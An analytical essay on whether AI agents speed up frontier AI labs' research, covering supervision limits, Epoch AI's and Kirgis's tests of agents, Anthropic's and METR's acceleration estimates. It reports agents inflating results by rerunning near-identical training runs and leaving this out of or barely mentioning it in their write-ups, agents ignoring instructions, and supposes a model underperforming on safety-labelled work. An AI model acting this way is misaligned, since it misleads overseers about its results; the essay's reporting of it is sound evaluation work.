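Faster agents don't help a worker get more done if her time to review their output is already the bottleneck. They only reduce the number of agents she needs. Bigger tasks help if she can still review each one in 15 minutes, which is optimistic to assume. Handing the review to another AI doubles the number of tasks she can complete, but only if she can trust that AI.

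If a worker starts more agents than she can keep up with, finished work piles up until she has time to read it. She could instead review less carefully, but then more mistakes would get through while her recorded use of agents kept rising. A growing number of agents therefore doesn't prove that people have found a way to supervise them.

### How often agents need help

The invented example allows 10 minutes for corrections, but real tasks vary widely. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

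OpenAI's November report measured how often agents finished tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Better choices save attention just as a better model does, but the harder jobs researchers keep still take up their day.

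Even large improvements in these rates may not raise the ceiling much at first. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes explaining and reviewing every task, and another 40 minutes whenever the agent needs help. These times are invented, but the first two rates below are OpenAI's figures for the longer tasks.

| Tasks finished without help | Average attention per task | Tasks in five hours |
|---|---|---|
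| 13% (March 2026) | 50 minutes | 6.0 |
| 35% (October 2026) | 41 minutes | 7.3 |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 19 minutes | 15.8 |

The share of tasks finished without help nearly tripled, but the researcher can manage only about a fifth more tasks because most still need her. Raising that share from 35% to 90% would more than double the number she can manage. If this is roughly right, the limit imposed by supervision will ease slowly at first, then quickly as agents become reliable.

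The number of agents a researcher can supervise also depends on the task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If only the failures need the extra 40 minutes, a researcher could supervise almost 13 checks in five hours, but fewer than seven of the coding tasks. An average for a whole lab is therefore a poor guide to any one person's limit.

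### What OpenAI's researchers do with their time

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October. That is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents working around the clock. Some of this time probably fell overnight, when nobody was watching. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at their average daily peak. In its September report, OpenAI included subagents (agents started by other agents) in such peaks. A researcher may never deal with a subagent directly, so a peak of four doesn't mean she was closely supervising four separate jobs.

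There is more evidence about what agents do than about how researchers spend the time agents save them. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent tokens into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the tokens went to writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a tiny share.

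Planning needs fewer tokens than coding, so this measure could understate how often researchers discuss plans with an agent. But the result fits OpenAI's view that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Anthropic's staff described a similar change in 2025. One estimated that at least 70% of his work had shifted from writing code to reviewing and revising it.

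OpenAI's researchers value the agents, but in interviews for the November report they criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of low-quality output, or "AI slop". Slop takes up people's time even if nobody uses it, because somebody has to read enough of it to reject it.

In the report's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative was no agents at all, this implies that six people with agents are worth about as much to them as ten without, or about 1.7 people each. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers estimated for themselves in March. The two questions are very different, and it is easy to answer a hypothetical one carelessly. But the survey question does make people consider what their colleagues contribute, including the attention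 that a smaller team would lose.

### Deadlines, new models and old habits

By OpenAI's account, its average engineer took about eight months to move most of their AI work to Codex. Its researchers were slower still.

Part of the slow uptake must be due to weaker models. Willison guesses that a new internal model caused the steep rise in researchers' use during the summer. But habit can also delay adoption of a tool that is already good enough.

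Suppose an engineer can make a certain kind of fix by hand in four hours. Her first fix with an agent would take six hours, because she has to learn how to use it, and later ones would take two. She would break even on the second fix and save two hours on every one after that. But if the first fix is due in five hours, she will sensibly do it by hand, and she will do the same with the next one if it is just as urgent. This can go on for months, even though she knows the agent would save her time. Giving her a free afternoon to learn the agent may do more for adoption than giving her a better model.

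Trust also takes time to build. One Anthropic engineer compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which he first used only for unfamiliar routes and now follows even on his daily commute.

Frequent new models make some of this learning obsolete. A new model makes different mistakes, and instructions written for the old one may make it work less well. Suppose, as a guess, that an engineer needs eight hours to adapt to each model. With a new one every 57 days, she has about 41 working days to recover that time, so switching is worthwhile only if the new model saves her at least 12 minutes a day. With one new model a year, two minutes a day would be enough. Staff at a lab that upgrades quickly may therefore be right to skip a small improvement, although someone who only asks for simple bug fixes may need no time to adapt.

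Habits can also change quickly when a company makes time for it, as OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters showed during the training push in spring 2026.

### When agents save attention

Agents can also reduce the demands colleagues make on one another. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. OpenAI says attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and now uses the time to improve its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

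A question in such a channel takes time from the expert who answers it and from the person who asks, who may wait hours for a reply. If an agent can find the fault, both save that time. More reliable research systems could also explain some of the decline, but colleagues told OpenAI that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Researchers have evidently changed at least one habit, that of asking a person first.

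Anthropic's session records show that the average number of human messages in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025. Over the same period, the longest run of actions that Claude took in a session without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Messages fell by a third, but the attention each session required may have fallen by less, since each message may follow a longer review. Staff also used some of the time they saved to take on extra tasks, which still needed supervision. They estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, or roughly a sixth of all their work, would not have happened without it.

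### Are these limits weaker inside labs?

People outside the labs face the same demands on their attention. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* reports that a growing number of heavy users feel "mentally fried" from supervising several agents at once. It also describes how Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor, asked Claude Code to update his five-year-old paper on voting by mail. The agent quickly gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to check the work by hand. The agent had missed some data and coded some of the rest wrongly, and Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision by someone at PhD level.

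Academic scientists also spend more effort on difficult requests. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and they did so more often when a request needed more expertise than others within the same kind of task. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's intervention rate, because over half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, not tasks that take a person many hours. But the pattern suggests that people check and correct AI most where their own knowledge matters most, whether or not they work at an AI lab.

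Labs have some ways to ease the limit that staff attention places on model use. Saved skills shorten the instructions each task needs, automatic review can take over some checking, and staff who know the models well may spot a bad result sooner. Labs' habits also seem to have changed faster than their customers'.

Most customers, however, are far from the limit on how many agents they can supervise. About two-thirds of Codex users at other organisations never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues examined. Someone who runs one agent at a time can probably find the attention for a second, so habit, training or a shortage of suitable tasks is more likely to be holding them back. Lab staff, like the heaviest users elsewhere, therefore seem mostly to have reached the limit on attention sooner. A direct test would compare the minutes of supervision a similar task takes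 at a lab and at an ordinary firm, but nobody has published those figures.

Customers may also benefit from adopting agents later. If an insurer's engineers start running five agents each in 2027, they will probably have models that need less help than the models OpenAI's researchers were supervising in the summer of 2026.

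## Is frontier research too novel for AI assistants to help?

Some parts of frontier research are too new for AI agents, mainly choosing what to test and deciding when to give up on an idea. Most of the other work is ordinary engineering, which agents already do well. In one 2026 test, agents did all the engineering for two research papers without human help, but expert graders rejected both papers.

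### Why new work might be hard for a model

Models learn from existing text and code. An engineer at an online shop who asks an agent for a payment form wants something that thousands of programmers have already written. A researcher at a frontier lab may be testing an unpublished training method in code that only her colleagues have seen. If models depend on having seen similar work, agents should help least with the research that labs consider most important. OpenAI's researchers moved to Codex later than its engineers, which fits this argument, although habit and weaker models could also explain the delay.

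Some critics hold that models only recombine their training data or fall back on the most common answer. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* disputes this, citing training with automatic checks. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. As in natural selection, variation followed by selection can produce something that wasn't there at the start. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

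This reply is convincing where a computer can check the result quickly, such as by testing a proof or timing a program. It is less convincing for choosing research questions, because a computer can't check in advance whether a question will still matter months later.

Private code is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because an agent with access can read it. If a lab stores its training data in a format no outsider has seen, the agent can open the file that defines the format, as a new employee would. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, which public training data can hardly have covered. Unwritten knowledge is a bigger problem, as the Anthropic engineer with the "cold start problem" found.

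### How much of a new project is familiar work?

The main reply to the novelty argument is that even a new idea needs a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic divides building a frontier model into research and engineering, and engineering includes writing code, setting up computing systems and overseeing training. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) argues that agents now code well enough to automate a major component of AI research and development. He cites Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the claim. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats a similar claim, that much of AI research reduces to software engineering, as an assumption readers have to grant.

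OpenAI's breakdown of agent use offers some evidence. It uses a list of more than sixty research tasks, in six phases, that Epoch AI compiled from published work and brainstorming. The table applies the phases to an invented project, in which a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it trained on its hardest problems twice.

| Phase | What it covers | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
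| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | picking this idea over five others |
| Design | research ideas and engineering plans | defining "hardest" and planning a fair comparison |
| Build | code and datasets | changing the program that feeds problems to the model |
| Run | training and test runs, hardware | starting the runs and restarting one that crashes |
| Analyse | experiments and models | checking whether the gain is larger than chance |
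| Communicate | findings, feedback, status | writing up the result for the team |

The idea's novelty matters most in the first two phases. It can also make the analysis harder, since nobody knows what a normal result looks like. But if a run crashes because a disk is full, the fix is the same whether the training method is new or ten years old.

OpenAI's token records are consistent with this account, since agent use grew in every phase between January and August 2026 while high-level planning remained a very small share of that use. Researchers may also keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it.

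Token counts measure agents' activity rather than researchers' hours. Most research hours plausibly go to familiar work, but no lab has published the time records that would confirm this. If it is right, agents could save a lot of time without contributing any ideas. Suppose a project takes 200 hours, including 30 for deciding what to do and designing it. If agents halve only the other 170 hours, the researcher spends 115 hours instead of 200, though the saving is worth much less if the idea was poor.

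OpenAI also found that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July 2026 across several task lengths, measured by how long a person would need. Agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks. The success rates leave out tasks with unclear outcomes. Checking whether an agent fixed a fault is easier than checking its interpretation of a puzzling result, so the rates probably describe familiar work better than original work. OpenAI hasn't published success rates broken down by how new the tasks were.

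### New results on tasks with a clear score

Agents can produce new results in AI research when a score measures their progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat expert humans, including one on training a small language model faster. In March 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which an agent repeatedly changes a small model's training code, runs it, and checks the score.

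Labs have also used agents on their own products. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a short, fairly vague prompt to post-train a smaller model called Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol chose the training settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention it. Sol had to make many decisions, but running a post-training script is familiar work at a lab.

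### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

A harder test is whether an agent can come up with a useful method itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used to train AI) to develop a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access.

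Epoch AI compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen the paper. Any new technique with a similar gain would have counted, even if it wasn't SDPO.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When the evaluators compared scores at similar running times and left out parts that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

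Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If a method has no effect but scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, score about 1.5 points above the mean. A researcher who sees only that run will think the method works. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. A lab using such an agent would have to check its results carefully, which would take up some of the time the agent saves.

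The agents in Epoch AI's test had trouble making even a known method work, so novelty was not the only obstacle. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished, and both showed signs of having memorised the method, SDPO. This helped Astra, which got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original.

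The test covers only one kind of problem and compares the agents with a published success, although human researchers also try many ideas that fail, most of which never become papers. Epoch AI's summary doesn't report how a person would have done with the same assignment and number of chips, so achieving 15% of SDPO's gain doesn't mean the agents have 15% of a typical researcher's ability.

Fable 5's result is especially hard to interpret because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If Anthropic's researchers use a version without that limit, outside tests understate how much the model helps them.

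### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They asked it to answer the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answers. An author of each paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

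One question was whether researchers can split a model's "persona" into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as hospital records, has become less accurate because new data differ from the old. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips, and web access.

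| Score | Persona paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

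The agents weren't short of ideas either. Both graders thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and originality was the highest or joint highest of each paper's four detailed scores. The agents struggled after their first experiments gave disappointing results. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for could not work. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts can't prove that.

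Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started over. Both had plenty of time left and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An experienced researcher might have spent the first day testing one promising idea on a larger dataset before dropping it.

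The team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, in case the first agent software was to blame. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, using up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began testing one at a larger scale. It found a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, but its paper still made no new contribution.

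With only two questions, the study can't show how often agents would fail at research in general. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent far longer than six days on their own work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that runaway AI self-improvement would come soon. They released the reviews and many of the records so that others could check their interpretation. Both papers scored so low that a slightly kinder reviewer probably wouldn't have accepted either.

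Newer models may do better, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same study, says that targeted training might overcome these weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides some evidence that they persisted into November. It tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI doesn't train frontier models, so secret training methods can't explain that result.

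In both Epoch AI's training test and the Kirgis study, agents worked alone, which is not how labs mostly use them. A lab researcher can tell an agent to keep testing an idea, use better data or start again. If she makes those few decisions herself, she may still get most of the benefit of the agent's engineering. Neither test measured how much more a person and an agent achieve together.

### How Claude can lead a quarter of Anthropic's research work

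The rejected papers seem hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic used a scale that Epoch AI proposed, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where a person only supervises, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

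Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

None of the measured work reached AL5, and Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of it. On roughly two-thirds of the work, therefore, Claude collaborated but didn't lead. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led about 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise took place within five months. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time.

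The 26% covers engineering as well as original research. If 70% of the measured work were engineering, Claude could reach 26% by leading 37% of the engineering and none of the rest. In that case, agents might still be unable to write a good research paper alone, but the novelty of frontier research wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from handing over a large part of the work.

The figure is uncertain because Claude supplied both the evidence and the ratings. If a Claude model tends to overrate Claude's contribution, the figure will be too high, but that bias would less easily explain the rise from 1% to 26%, as long as the method stayed the same. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University, warned that evidence about automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly,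 which will make the trend easier to follow but won't give outsiders the underlying records.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

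The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" mean that people still make the most original decisions. They choose the question and decide what would count as an answer, two things the agents in the Kirgis study did badly. OpenAI could therefore have built its intern even though agents can't yet complete an open-ended project. The company says its measurements show that it reached the goal, but it doesn't give a threshold, such as how many of these tasks the system must complete.

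In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. His employer sells the model, and he was comparing only what each could do for him at the time, though an intern may also become a colleague who chooses good questions.

### Poor work with another cause

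An agent can do badly on frontier research for reasons other than the novelty of the work. Both agents in the main Kirgis experiments broke simple rules unrelated to the research question. NeurIPS allowed nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without a full review. The agents also acknowledged the rules on how long to explore, then ignored them. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest AI reviewing tool available, but only one used it.

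Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions over several days of work. An agent could do the same on a long but familiar job, such as moving an insurer's old claims system to a new database.

In principle, a model's training could also make it do worse on certain subjects. Suppose an agent does poor work on a coding job that a researcher has described as safety research. She might reasonably conclude that her project is too novel for the model and go back to doing it by hand. She could check by giving the agent the same job without mentioning safety. If the results improve, novelty probably didn't cause the poor work.

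## Does faster adoption make the labs' research faster?

Heavy use of agents has probably sped up Anthropic's research, but by much less than use has grown. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI's help explained most of the change. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. At ordinary software firms, agents have increased the amount of code without clearly increasing the amount of finished software.

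### Why 3.1 agent-workdays is not a threefold speed-up

By mid-August 2026, agents working in parallel in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a combined 24.8 hours per eight-hour human workday, or 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the hours people worked.

Running time measures how long agents were busy, which can differ greatly from how much work they saved. Suppose a researcher's agents run for 25 hours in one day. One agent spends ten hours watching a training run, which she could have done with 20 minutes of glancing at a chart. Others spend nine hours on a fix that she throws away. In the remaining six hours, agents write code that would have taken her three hours. The agents have saved her 3 hours and 20 minutes, minus the time she spent instructing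 and checking them. On another day, an agent might finish in an hour a job that would have taken her a week. Running time alone isn't enough to tell which kind of day is more common.

The benefit also depends on how much of the job AI helps with. If AI speeds up only part of a job, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI helps with and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. In a ten-hour project with five hours of coding and five hours of other work, p is 0.5 if AI helps only with the coding. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, it takes half an hour and the whole project takes 5.5 hours. The overall speed-up is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8.

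| Share of work that AI helps with | That part is 2 times as fast | That part is 10 times as fast | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |

To triple a researcher's speed, AI would have to make about three-quarters of her work ten times as fast, counting the time she spends supervising it. If an agent does a job that would have taken her five hours while she works on something else, but she spends an hour explaining and checking it, that job is only five times as fast.

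### What is eight times as much code worth?

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024. In a July analysis, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research this represents. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If researchers spent half their time coding and always needed code and other work in the same proportions, even instant coding could at most double their output of both. Since Anthropic's code grew eightfold, its staff must be using code in place of other work, writing code they could do without, or both. For example, a researcher who can't decide between three designs might once have spent a day thinking about them, but can now have agents build all three instead.

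Kwa's simplest model allows for this kind of substitution:

researcher speed-up = M^β

In the model, research speeds up by a factor of M^β, where M is how many times as much code researchers produce with AI, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If they produce eight times as much code and used to spend half their time coding, research becomes about 2.8 times as fast. The model assumes that AI helps only with code.

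Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, and the answer hardly changed.

| How well code replaces other work | Code written per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
| Very well | 4.2 times as much | 95% | 3.07 |

If writing code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers would write eight times as much only if agents made it extremely quick, which would also leave them far more time for everything else. If it is a very good substitute, they would spend nearly all day on it, so a smaller gain per hour would be enough to produce the eightfold rise.

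The estimate depends more on the share of time spent coding before AI, which Kwa is unsure of. His formula gives a speed-up of 1.9 if that share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. He also thinks AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, which lowers the estimate from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

One objection is that AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that range comes from only ten people. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

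Agents also make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. At METR, for example, someone made a tool that draws the links between all the tasks in a project. Kwa quotes a colleague, Nate Rush, who suggested that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give a speed-up of about 1.6.

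Kwa has a good reply to the objection that AI writes longer code. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so longer code can explain little of it. The extra code could still be less useful, and some of it goes into products like Claude Code, which can earn money without improving the next model. But AI also helps researchers with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

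### Why research speeds up less than researchers do

A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast still has to wait for chips to test her ideas. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing)^0.45

The table holds computing constant to isolate the effect of AI's help.

| Assumption | Researcher speed-up | Research speed-up |
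|---|---|---|
| Rush's discounts for long and low-value code | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| All the extra code is as good as the old | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| What a doubling of research speed would need | 3.5 | 2.0 |

This helps explain how Anthropic could report huge increases in code while saying in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress. It also shows how much the speed of research depends on chips. If a lab's computing triples in a year, the same rule implies that research speeds up by about 1.6 times even without help from AI.

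### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Kwa worked from one published number. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people then studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores (including those of unreleased models), computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

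The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Current rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
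| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The higher estimate, 1.9 times the old rate, would mean that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, while the lower estimate of 1.1 times would mean it barely sped up. METR suggests that the figure may be lower with all developers included because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

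METR guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That matches the research speed-up implied by Kwa's central estimate, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Researchers saw "signs of life", but AI had not yet made highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so most of its benefit must have come from helping people with their work.

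Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and several intermediate measures. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

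There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. METR lives on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free tokens, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain for the Associated Press. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The result also seems to have surprised the organisation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

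### Could something else have caused the acceleration?

The main rival explanation is reasoning training. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its scores on the capabilities index began rising about twice as fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's scores showed no such change then. They sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

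This is a good explanation for how the acceleration began, and METR agrees that causes other than AI's help probably mattered in late 2025. It may not explain why progress was still fast in autumn 2026, when Anthropic's staff were using agents far more. METR credits AI with the continued pace, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't settle the question.

A single large improvement could also look like a lasting change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay refitted METR's graph and found that the data fitted a jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This is still a substantial acceleration, but smaller than METR's main estimate. According to Mowshowitz, a one-off jump would fit the scores for public models alone fairly well, but the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

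Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her argument has three steps:

1. A model improves through more training compute and through better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra progress. To double the overall pace, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
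2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing doesn't grow faster, researchers need the square of that speed-up, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help over time. She puts the speed-up needed now at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

The tenfold speed-up that Cotra's model requires is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times for the spring. Either AI was helping much more by October, or other causes contributed more than METR thinks, or the model's requirement is too high. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times with internal models, which would support the first possibility, but this is weak evidence because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt's rule requires a researcher speed-up of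 only 3.5 times to double the pace of research, partly because it leaves out Cotra's first and third steps. Because these two reasonable models differ almost threefold in the speed-up they require, nobody can yet work out a lab's pace of progress from how productive its staff feel.

Benchmark progress may also overstate progress in real work. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of its tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a projection from benchmark scores with OpenAI's records of its researchers' tasks. The projection implied that the best agents on 1 September would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. The comparison exaggerates the agents' weakness, because real tasks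 are messier than test questions and some may have been impossible as the researcher described them. Still, doubling the rate at which a lab's models improve on tests may not double the rate at which they become more useful in research.

### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

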